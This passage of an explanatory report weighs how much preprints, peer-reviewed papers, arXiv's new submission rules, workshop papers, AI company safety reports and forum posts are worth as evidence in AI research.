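Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that giving each ICLR 2027 paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take another 50 working years. In their simulation, the extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

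Conferences have also tried to limit submissions. ICLR 2027 limited each author to 20 papers, of which at most one could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the language-processing conferences, introduced a cap of 20 in October 2026. ICLR still received more than twice as many papers as the year before. Fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded 20 papers in 2026, so that cap could not have reduced submissions much. The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer may have reduced them more, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

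In 2026, ICML offered free registration to the best quarter of reviewers and could reject all papers by reviewers who neglected their duties. It also asked authors with several submissions to rank them, and flagged papers whose review scores differed widely from the ranking. An analysis of ICML 2023 supports using these rankings, since adjusting review scores for them brought the scores closer to a paper's expected review score. But the expected score is only what reviewers would give on average, and reviewers can share the same mistake.

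*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov et al., 2026) proposes a more radical change, which is to spend less effort on most papers and more on the best. Twenty authors of other submissions would judge a short summary of each paper, and only the leading papers would get full reviews. In a simulation with as much disagreement as among reviewers at ICLR 2027, the scheme found 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% for three full reviews per paper, and took about half the expert time. The simulation assumes that an author reading a summary judges about as well as a reviewer reading the whole paper. That may be true of a paper's significance, but nobody can check a proof or an experiment from a summary.

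## Are preprints weaker evidence than published papers?

Preprints are somewhat weaker evidence than published papers on average, but peer review explains only part of the gap. Most papers change little between the preprint and the published version. Preprints that never reach a journal or conference are a weaker group, partly because reviewers rejected some and authors never submitted others. The answer therefore depends on which preprints and papers are compared.

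### The same paper before and after review

Comparing a preprint with its published version shows most clearly what review adds, because the authors, data and topic stay the same. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) did this for arXiv papers published in journals available through the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers compared each pair using five measures of text similarity and concluded that the text generally changed very little.

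Authors can post revised versions of a preprint on arXiv. Of the papers in the comparison, 58% had more than one version, against 35% on arXiv as a whole. If the latest preprint already included changes that reviewers asked for, it would resemble the published article, making review seem to have little effect. The researchers therefore compared the earliest versions too, which made almost no difference, at least for titles.

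A published paper can reach a different conclusion from its preprint even when the wording is similar. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, agrees that most papers change little in review, but points out in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that adding the word "no" is a tiny change with a large effect.

Somebody has to read both versions to detect such changes, and the main studies that do this are biomedical. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared abstracts from early 2020. The conclusions changed in 17.2% of the abstracts on Covid-19 and 7.2% of those on other subjects, though most of these changes did not alter the paper's main message.

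One round of review at an AI conference probably changes a paper less than review at a biomedical journal. The journal can send a manuscript back for revision several times, while NeurIPS decides on the original submission. But AI authors often revise a rejected paper before submitting it to another conference, so the published version may differ considerably from the first preprint.

Fabricated references are a stricter test of review. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 2,241 preprints with untraceable references on bioRxiv, a biology repository, and checked their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained, so editors, reviewers and authors together had removed about one in seven.

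### Preprints that reach a venue and preprints that don't

In computer science, the preprints that later appear in a journal or conference look better than the rest. Lin and colleagues found that the published preprints in their sample had more citations and tended to have more revisions, more authors, longer reference lists and available source code.

Reviewers pick out the good papers to some extent, but authors' choices about what to submit can produce a large gap in quality between published papers and other preprints on their own. Suppose researchers post 1,000 preprints. They submit 700, of which 80% are sound, and hold back 300 that they have doubts about, of which 40% are sound. If reviewers accept half of the submissions at random, about 80% of the 350 accepted papers will be sound. The other 650 preprints consist of the 350 rejected papers and the 300 that nobody submitted, and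 about 62% of them will be sound. Random acceptance therefore still leaves a gap of about 18 percentage points between published papers and the rest.

This is a selection effect, because the groups already differed before the review that is supposed to explain the difference. Persistence adds to the effect, since acceptance decisions are noisy and authors who keep resubmitting will often succeed. If each conference accepted 22.7% of submissions, as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, and every attempt were an independent draw, authors who submitted a paper up to four times would get in 64% of the time without improving it. Some preprints were never accepted because their authors gave up early, or work at companies and have little need for a conference's approval.

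Citations can't measure how much the reviewers contributed, because publication and early posting both attract readers. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) studied only papers accepted at leading computer science conferences. Those posted on arXiv before acceptance received 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for the venue and the authors' standing. The researchers do not treat this as proof that early posting causes citations, since authors may post their most promising work early.

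A preprint's age matters for the same reason. The lack of a published version is almost no evidence against a three-month-old preprint, because the reviews may not be back yet. After three years, it is a mild warning sign, and a weaker one if the authors had no reason to submit the work.

### All preprints and all published papers

No computer science study seems to have rated the quality of random samples of preprints and published papers, but biomedical researchers have done this. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro et al., 2020) used a checklist of details that a paper ought to report. Published articles from 2016 reported about 5.0 percentage points more of the items than bioRxiv preprints did. Between preprints and their own published versions, the difference was 4.7 points. The two differences are so close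 that most of the gap could come from journals' requirements, and little of it from journals selecting better-reported papers.

The direction of that result probably carries over to AI, but the size may not. BioRxiv was young in 2016, and most of its users were preparing articles for journals. ArXiv's AI papers include student projects, company reports and papers that several conferences have rejected, so selection should matter more there. The checklist also measures only reporting, so a paper that fully describes a bad experiment can still score well.

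More recently, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by searching several databases for each title. Some titles had always been untraceable because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the share of untraceable titles before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

| Collection | Contents | Invented references, August 2025 |
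|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 0.27% |

In the closest comparison in the table, biology preprints had slightly fewer invented references than peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The rates vary far more between preprint repositories than between preprints and articles. Field seems to matter more than review, and computer science has a higher rate than physics or mathematics, so the rate for AI preprints is probably above arXiv's average. Experience matters too, since senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers without them.

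News reports about arXiv sometimes say that one paper in 277 contains a fabricated reference, but that figure is for biomedical papers, not arXiv preprints. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) traces it to a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues about papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026. The Next Web quotes the figure in an article about arXiv's penalties, but correctly says that it comes from biomedicine and that the affected papers had passed peer review.

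One in 277 (0.36%) is close to arXiv's 0.39%, but the first is a share of papers and the second a share of references. Counted by paper, arXiv looks worse than 1 in 277. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with some untraceable references, but no more than a tenth of the list, had risen by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in PubMed Central.

Even 1.4 points is several times Topaz's rate of one in 458 papers for 2025, so the two methods don't measure the same thing. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million. They would have missed any invented reference without either. Zhao and colleagues infer the number of invented references from a trend and don't confirm each one.

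### Why researchers post preprints, and how they judge them

For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction for about an hour each about their preprint habits. Five posted everything they wrote, two had never posted a preprint, and the others posted some of their work.

Thirteen researchers mentioned visibility as a reason to post preprints. Conferences release thousands of papers at once, and one doctoral student used preprints to get attention before that happened. Another student's preprint of a workshop paper was cited more than any of her other work, including her conference papers. Nine described posting preprints as the norm in their community. Many also feared that rivals would publish the same idea first, and one recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. A preprint's date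 can establish who was first, and job applicants can use preprints to show work that is still under review.

Frustration with peer review was nearly as common. Eleven complained that reviews were poor or too strict, and seven that they took too long. One professor had a paper rejected after two years of review and a round of minor revisions. She also described colleagues who changed their papers to satisfy reviewers' misguided comments and left the version they preferred on arXiv. In such cases the published version may be worse than the preprint, and studies of text similarity can't detect this.

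Ten of the 15 still worried about the lack of quality control. The most experienced, a professor with more than 30 years in research, said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv", including papers that no venue would accept. An assistant professor asked why she should have to cite a preprint that reviewers would have rejected nine times out of ten.

When Zhou and colleagues asked directly about quality, eight participants thought neither preprints nor published papers were better by default, and three thought published papers were better. One person appears in both groups. A few said review made little difference, including a student who had stopped browsing conference proceedings and chose papers by relevance.

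With only fifteen participants, most of them contacted directly by email, the interviews can show what reasons researchers have but not how common each reason is. Half the participants were students, who stand to gain most from early visibility. No one rated actual papers, so the interviews show how researchers regard preprints but do not test whether that reputation is deserved.

### Preprints make anonymous review less anonymous

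A preprint shows its authors' names, which double-blind review is meant to hide from reviewers. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey by Rastogi and colleagues in which over a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences said they had searched online for papers assigned to them.

Other reviewers learn who wrote a paper by accident. A reviewer who searches online to check whether an idea is new may see the preprint as the first result. Social media posts announcing a paper also reach reviewers who weren't looking for it. The main conferences on language processing used to bar authors from posting or publicising a paper shortly before submission, but they have dropped that rule.

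Reviewers' scores can be affected by knowing who wrote a paper. In another study that Zhou and colleagues cite, reviewers with little confidence in their own judgment were more likely to give high scores to papers by well-known authors. This doesn't prove bias, because famous researchers may also write better papers, but the WSDM experiment did find a bias in their favor. Some researchers argue, however, that posting a paper early doesn't make it more likely to be accepted.

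A preprint can help researchers at less prestigious institutions reach readers they would not otherwise have, but it gives up the anonymity in peer review that protects them most. Acceptance is also slightly weaker evidence of a published paper's quality if the reviewers knew that a famous laboratory wrote it.

### What arXiv's moderators look for

ArXiv began in 1991 as a way for physicists to share papers with colleagues they knew. It relied on reputation, because anyone who posted bad work would embarrass themselves in front of people whose opinion mattered.

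Much of the process still depends on trust. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that a paper by an established author with a clean record usually goes through unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. Most of the time, a volunteer moderator glances at the title and abstract, often recognises the names, and lets the paper pass. Moderators put a smaller number of papers on hold because they are in the wrong category, fall outside arXiv's scope, are plainly nonsense, or contain something odd that needs checking.

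arXiv's quick screening catches some bad work. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and estimated that, by August 2025, 2.2% of their references were invented, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators do not check reference lists systematically, so they presumably rejected these papers for other faults. But they reject only a minority of submissions, and 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation.

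### Four new rules in a year

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Staff and moderators had almost 9,000 support tickets to handle from that month's papers. ArXiv's AI category grew fastest, with more than six times as many submissions as two years before. Some news coverage wrongly applies that figure to all of computer science.

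| From | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need prior acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Submitting unchecked output from a language model can bring a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three active submissions at a time |

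Under arXiv's May rule, authors may use language models, but they risk a ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output. Examples include references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, or a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. Thomas Dietterich, who announced the rule as chair of arXiv's computer science section, reasoned that after finding such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper".

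The Next Web reported that after the one-year ban, authors would need peer-reviewed acceptance for everything they submitted. Sigurðsson later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically lifts the requirement after three such papers. ArXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody added their names without permission.

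These penalties work only on careless authors. A model can write a fluent paper with real references and a false result, and nothing in the text would show that the result is false. Sigurðsson says detection tools exist but take a lot of work to test and soon go out of date as models and users change.

### Objections to the two-paper limit

The October 2026 limit drew the broadest criticism because it applies to everyone in every field. Avasthi (2026), in an essay drafted with the chatbot Claude, argues that arXiv has tied the amount of science that can appear each month to how much time its volunteers have. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now go from question to answer in days, and Avasthi considers the result human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so an author who misjudges what the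 moderators want loses half of that month's allowance.

Dietterich replied that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). People who submit good papers then wait days or weeks. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a reasonable submission rate. Moderators could already restrict prolific submitters at their discretion, but the new rule sets the same limit for all such submitters.

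Both sides are probably right about the authors they have in mind. The limit is crude because it delays a productive scientist's third good paper but allows anyone's first two bad ones. Still, the delay usually does that scientist little harm. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, and according to the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations are likely to avoid it by taking turns. Spammers with willing co-authors can do the same.

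Submissions did not fall in October, the first month under the limit. ArXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the limit, but one month of data is too little to tell.

### Safety surveys and position papers

The October 2025 rule matters most for AI safety, because much writing on governance and strategy consists of surveys, which summarise existing research, or position papers, which argue for a view. According to 404 Media, arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Officially, arXiv had never routinely accepted either type, but moderators had made exceptions for good ones when such papers were rare.

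Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology, as The Decoder noted. Researchers can still post an experiment on deceptive chatbots directly to arXiv, but not a survey of such experiments or an essay arguing that governments should require them.

That survey would now have to be accepted by a journal or conference before it could be posted on arXiv. ICML has run a track for position papers since 2024, but a conference takes about four months to decide, and a survey of a fast-moving subject can be out of date by then. Acceptance by a workshop, where many safety papers first appear, is generally not enough. The Alignment Journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint, so anyone sending it a survey would have to post the text somewhere other than arXiv. Stanford researchers can use their library's repository, but researchers without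 an institution have fewer choices and may turn to a forum or a personal website, where fewer academics will look.

The rule responds to a real problem. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 50 survey papers on AI from arXiv and judged 13 references to be fabricated. All 13 were in four of the surveys, and seven were in a single survey with 336 references. But two of the four surveys went online in November and December 2025, after the rule took effect. Either they had already passed peer review or moderators let them through without it, and in both cases the rule didn't keep them out.

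Nobody appears to have counted the safety papers that arXiv has turned away, so it is unclear how much the field has lost. The rule may mislead anyone using arXiv to track safety research, since governance papers could appear to decline after October 2025 when their authors have only moved elsewhere. A recent computer science survey on arXiv should have passed peer review, so a literature review that excludes everything on arXiv as unreviewed would now be wrong about these surveys.

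### The preprint that MIT disowned

In late 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. The paper described a large American company that had given 1,018 of its scientists, in random order, access to an AI tool for discovering materials. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best researchers nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

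Random assignment on that scale would have made this some of the best evidence available on how AI affects research. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and the press covered it widely. The student submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who could not resolve them and alerted MIT. MIT held a confidential review and announced on 16 May that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, since the author had not done so, and said that the author was no longer at MIT. It did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

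The case shows that an unreviewed result can spread widely in six months. It is weaker evidence that peer review would have stopped the result, because journal referees normally work from the manuscript and cannot see a company's confidential records. An outside reader raised the alarm, and was able to scrutinize the paper because it had been posted publicly.

None of arXiv's newer rules would have caught the paper either, because it was a research article, not a survey, and its author had a respected affiliation and was not submitting papers in large numbers. Readers could have noticed that all the data came from one unnamed company and that nobody else could check them, but this would also have been true if the journal had published the paper.

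## What are workshop papers, company reports and forum posts worth as evidence?

Safety results often appear in workshop papers, company reports or forum posts months before a journal or conference could publish them. Workshop papers get some outside review, but it is usually quick and lenient. Company reports can describe models that nobody else can examine, but the company decides what to include. Forum posts need no review before publication, though a popular one may get closer scrutiny afterwards than many conference papers do.

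### How workshops choose events and papers

The large conferences reject most workshop proposals. The figures below come from NeurIPS (2026), ICLR (2026) and, for ICML, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026).

| Conference | Proposals, 2026 | Accepted | Rate | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 22% | Organisers, advised by at least two reviewers per proposal |
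| ICML | 247 | 44 | 18% | Two workshop chairs, without outside reviewers |
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 30% | Workshop chairs, advised by reviewers |

These rates are little help in judging a workshop's papers, because the committees were assessing events. NeurIPS asked its reviewers to consider the organisers, speakers and logistics as well as the topic. Neu and Paquette, who chaired ICML's selection, thought that about 70 of the proposals would have made great workshops, but the venue had space for 44. ICLR's total also depended on the number of rooms. Once a conference has accepted a workshop, the workshop's organisers choose the papers by their own rules.

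Workshops vary widely in how much time they allow for review. ResponsibleFM, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on trustworthy AI, listed a submission deadline of 3 November and decisions on 7 November, which gave reviewers four days unless they had started on early submissions. SafeML, a 2026 workshop on safe machine learning, allowed three weeks, and RegML's *Call for Papers* for NeurIPS 2025 allowed 24 days. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) set aside five weeks and invited anyone interested to apply as a reviewer.

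A workshop paper can get as many reviews as a conference paper. The TrustLLM Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 promised at least three per paper. But workshops often drop the discussion that follows the reviews. The Actionable Interpretability workshop hid authors' names from reviewers and told authors there would be no rebuttal phase, so they could not correct a reviewer who had misread their paper.

A workshop paper may also have passed a stricter review than its label implies. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop takes papers that ICML has already accepted for its main programme, along with papers under review at NeurIPS and unpublished work. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* lists a double-blind track for papers that try to reproduce established interpretability results, and a separate track for two-page abstracts without double-blind review. Anyone relying on a workshop paper should therefore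 check which track it was in and whether a later version exists.

Safety results that tend to appear at workshops first include replications like these, failed experiments, early interpretability findings and reports of AI agents misbehaving. ICML 2026 had workshops on failure modes in AI agents and on technical AI governance, a subject that rarely appears in the main conference programmes.

### What a 70% acceptance rate means

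At ICLR 2025, the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which showcases negative results, accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32% (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, 2026). The workshop's rate seems normal, as Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives 60–70% as the usual range for workshops at the large machine learning conferences. A particular safety workshop may be stricter or more lenient.

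Acceptance at that rate would not be very informative even if the reviewers were perfect. Suppose that 50 of 100 submissions are sound and the workshop has room for 70. The reviewers would accept all the sound papers and fill the other 20 places with unsound ones, so 29% of the accepted papers would be unsound. A conference that accepted only 32 of the 100 could in principle avoid unsound papers entirely, though real reviewers make mistakes at both venues.

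Some tracks are even more lenient. Sakana AI describes another group that submitted partly machine-written papers to ICLR 2025's Tiny Papers track, which aims to be inclusive. The reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers.

### A machine-written paper passes review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested workshop review with researchers at two universities. Their system, The AI Scientist, uses language models to propose an idea, write and run the code, and draft the paper. They included three of its papers among the 43 submissions to the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", with permission from ICLR and the workshop's organisers. Reviewers knew that some papers might be machine-written but not which ones.

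One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. Lu and colleagues withdrew it before a final decision, as agreed in advance, but the organisers told them they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

People were more involved than the phrase "fully AI-generated" suggests. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system produced about forty ideas and the team picked three. The team then ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. Nobody edited the text or the code. The experiment shows that the system could produce one passable paper, but it doesn't show how often it would.

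The paper tested whether a neural network does better on unfamiliar arithmetic problems if its training penalises abrupt changes in its internal representations, and reported that the penalty did not help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data. That is a serious flaw in a test of generalisation, because a network can do well on problems it has already seen without having learned anything general.

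None of this came up in the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues printed, or in their summary of all three. The reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should work, and for tests on other types of network and more realistic tasks. One reviewer, who was confident in the assessment, wrongly described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, the memory it carries from one step to the next. The penalty acted on the representations of the inputs, which the paper had not made clear. The other reviewer chose a confidence level that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

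The case shows that three workshop reviewers can approve a readable paper with unsound data, and that the problem may be visible only in the code. Conference reviewers might have missed it too, since nearly all of them missed the flaw in the planted-flaw experiment. The AI system used models from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models write more convincing papers, so fluent writing is now even weaker evidence of careful work.

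Lu and colleagues submitted an account of the project to *Nature* in July 2025, and the journal accepted it seven months later. According to The Point's *AI scientists are changing research*, this slower peer review led them to describe more of the system's weaknesses than the preprint had, discuss the ethics at greater length, and tone down their claim to have automated the entire research process.

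### What AI companies publish

Companies publish safety research in several forms. A system card accompanies a new model and usually covers tests for dangerous skills, responses to harmful requests and, more recently, signs of deception. Posts on research blogs range from short progress notes to long experiments. Companies also write papers in academic style, post them on their own sites or on arXiv, and sometimes submit them to a conference later.

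The company's own staff do most of the checking before release, whatever form the report takes. They may ask outside testers to examine the model, but the company normally sets the terms of access. Results about the newest models tend to appear first in company reports, as does research that requires training a large model from scratch or looking inside a private one.

A policy institute's study gives a picture of this output as it was a few years ago. It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and found 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The researchers sorted the papers into nine approaches. They expected three approaches to remain neglected, because the companies had published little or nothing on them and had weak incentives to start:

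- building models with deliberate flaws in order to study them
- safety when several AI systems interact
- systems designed to be safe from the outset

The total of 80 is too low because the researchers found only papers that had certain keywords in their arXiv titles or were linked from the companies' websites. They also counted a series of short interpretability updates from Anthropic because the company's website called them papers, although Google DeepMind might have treated similar notes as blog posts. A company can therefore look more productive because it calls more of its work papers.

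*What holds AI safety together?* is a newer analysis, by social science doctoral students, of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The same three companies produced more of these papers than any other single institution. But they ranked well below leading universities on a measure of ties to other well-connected institutions, because they collaborated less with outsiders. Outside collaboration matters for the quality of evidence because a co-author from another institution may be the only independent person who has seen the data.

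The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and following forums, social media and well-known researchers. Their collection reflects what people in the field consider important, so it can't be used to update the earlier count.

### Selective release

A company can publish the results it likes and withhold the rest. Some of its reasons for withholding results may be good, since details of a safety technique could help people defeat it, but others are commercial. The policy institute's researchers considered how each line of research would affect a company's reputation, the regulation it faced and the usefulness of its products.

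A company's willingness to publish may depend on what it expects to find. It might avoid building deliberately flawed models because a striking result could strengthen the case for regulation. But one reader of the study pointed out that if researchers tried hard to produce a dangerous flaw and failed, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared, and a reason for less regulation.

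Selective publication can make a flaw look rarer than it is. Suppose that companies test 100 new models for a flaw that half of them have, and publish 90% of the tests that find no flaw but 60% of those that find one. Readers would see 45 clean results and 30 bad ones, and would conclude that 40% of the models had the flaw. Of the 25 unpublished results, 20 would be bad.

In that example, a missing result is a strong warning, because there is an 80% chance that the model has the flaw. But readers can only notice it's missing if they know the company ran the test. Companies could make omissions visible by announcing a fixed list of tests before testing begins, much as psychologists do with registered reports.

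A company's bad news about its own model is usually more credible than its reassurances, because the company has less to gain from inventing bad news. Reports about capabilities are an exception. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also advertises how powerful the model is, so it needs as much scrutiny as a claim of success.

### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Outsiders also often can't repeat a company's tests. The company may have tested an unreleased early version of the model, or a version without the safeguards that customers get. It may have to keep the questions secret, either because they contain dangerous material, as a good test of knowledge about biological weapons does, or because a model could learn published answers during training. Even when the model is public, the company may replace it before other researchers finish their work.

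A low score in a system card may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or badly written instructions. A reader cannot tell which without the questions and the scoring rules.

The companies can reply that only their staff can test a model before its release, compare versions from different stages of training or look up what was in the training data. If readers ignored company reports, they would usually have no independent research to use instead. This argument is strong when the model is unreleased.

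It is much weaker for research that can use any capable model. Academics can often repeat such experiments on models whose weights anyone can download. Commenters on the policy institute's study thought that most safety research came from outside the leading companies. One guessed that outside researchers had written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model.

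Companies can also partly answer the objection by letting outsiders test a model before release. How much this adds depends on what the testers may examine, how long they have, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. If a company reports only that outside experts tested the model, readers can't judge any of these conditions.

### How forum review works

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum publish research agendas, conceptual arguments, forecasts, small experiments and criticism of other people's papers. Much of this work would be too short, too speculative or too unusual for a conference. Readers comment on posts and vote on them, and the votes affect how many others see them. Some readers also rerun the analysis. The Alignment Forum's founders chose a website over a journal or conference because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

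The policy institute's count of company papers received this kind of review when its researchers posted the study on LessWrong. A reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research compared the published spreadsheet with the papers they remembered. The spreadsheet omitted about half of the company's interpretability papers from the period and labelled two papers on other subjects as interpretability.

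The researchers replied in the comments that the reader had found an early spreadsheet labelled by the language model GPT-4o. They had since reviewed the labels by hand and assigned both papers to other categories. They accepted that papers were missing but declined to add the ones the reader listed, because including extra papers for one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

In this exchange, a specialist checked the data as well as the text, the researchers explained their method in more detail, and later readers can see both sides, all of which rarely happens in conference review. But the published total stayed at 80, so anyone who reads only the study's summary will still see that figure. The omissions probably matter less for the conclusion about neglected approaches, because the missing papers were on interpretability, which the companies were clearly not neglecting.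 Still, the search missed half the papers on that subject, so it could have missed a few on the others.

*What holds AI safety together?*, written by students, was posted specifically so that readers would check its results. One commenter replied that 200 papers was a small sample, since MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185. Adding the papers listed by MATS and similar organisations would bring in an estimated 400 to 500, many of them new to the collection.

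The same commenter suggested that universities might look more central than they are, because fellowship programmes use mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this was possible and planned to repeat the analysis on a larger collection. The commenter had found a plausible error, though nobody yet knew whether it changed the result.

### Where forum review fails

Both of those posts attracted readers with relevant knowledge, but many posts do not. In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of The Alignment Journal argue that informally reviewed work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. They have an interest in saying so, but it is a natural result of letting readers choose what to discuss. Readers can't tell whether a post has no comments because it is correct or because it is dull.

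Votes on a forum post don't establish that it is correct. People vote for posts that they find interesting or well written, or that they agree with, usually without repeating the calculations. Regular readers of one forum may also share assumptions that an outsider would question. A high score shows that a post was popular with that community, and perhaps that no reader spotted an obvious mistake.

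Even a prominent post can go a long time without formal evaluation. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which relied partly on redacted charts to draw conclusions about the limits of reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good answers. A themed week on the Effective Altruism Forum made the post better known in February 2026. In April, The Unjournal was still discussing whether to evaluate it (*Team Discussion*, 2026). The Unjournal is one of the few organisations set up to commission expert evaluations of research that is already public.

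Journal review may not produce much better comments than a forum does. *The case for a journal of AI alignment* claimed on the Alignment Forum that deep feedback is hard to get on arXiv or the forum itself. This surprised a reader who had published several peer-reviewed physics papers and whose only useful comment from journal reviewers had been about a typo. Forum comments and journal reviews both range from excellent to useless, but a journal editor at least makes sure that somebody reads the paper.

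### New venues for safety research

Safety researchers have started to set up their own venues. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its second conference in 2026. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a long-established scientific society, publishes the IASEAI proceedings, which include Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between safety and ethics. Publication in the proceedings doesn't show how closely the reviewers checked a paper.

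Eight senior editors oversee the Alignment Journal and usually appoint an action editor for each paper, according to *The Alignment Journal*. The journal first invited selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its website lists manuscripts under review, and researchers can volunteer to review a paper that interests them. This gives the journal an advantage that forums have, because people read most carefully when they have chosen the subject.

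Reviewers are anonymous during the review, but the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. Reviewers can see who wrote a paper because the preprint has to carry the authors' names, so they may favour well-known researchers, as they did in the WSDM experiment. The journal waives the preprint requirement for types of paper that the appropriate repository refuses, which should help researchers submit surveys that arXiv no longer accepts directly.

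Each accepted paper would come with a "reviewer abstract", one to three paragraphs in which a reviewer explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The reviewer should also warn readers if the authors have not shared the code or data needed to repeat the results. Authors who object to the wording can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they don't get them. This could give authors some power to soften criticism, although presumably few would withdraw.

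The founders also want to pay reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, or twice that for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders acknowledge that payment could cause disputes over quality or look suspicious to other academics, and that many government researchers could not accept it.

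They tried a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. This cost about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The abstracts caused very little conflict. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference's deadlines may have motivated reviewers as much as the money did.

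The journal's scope will limit how much unreviewed literature it can check. Its editors want claims that would remain significant if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading models, but will normally decline benchmark papers, governance research and tests of a model's capabilities that offer no theoretical advance. The journal could therefore publish an article based on a strong theoretical post from the Alignment Forum, but not most of the test results in a system card.

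## Should evidence that has not been peer-reviewed count?

Unreviewed evidence should count in most cases, as long as readers check each paper and give it no more weight than its methods and data justify. The five main arguments for including it vary greatly in strength. Two of the stronger ones are that some decisions can't wait for review and that some results exist only in company reports. The argument that preprints are free to read is weaker, because most reviewed AI papers are free too.

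### Some decisions cannot wait

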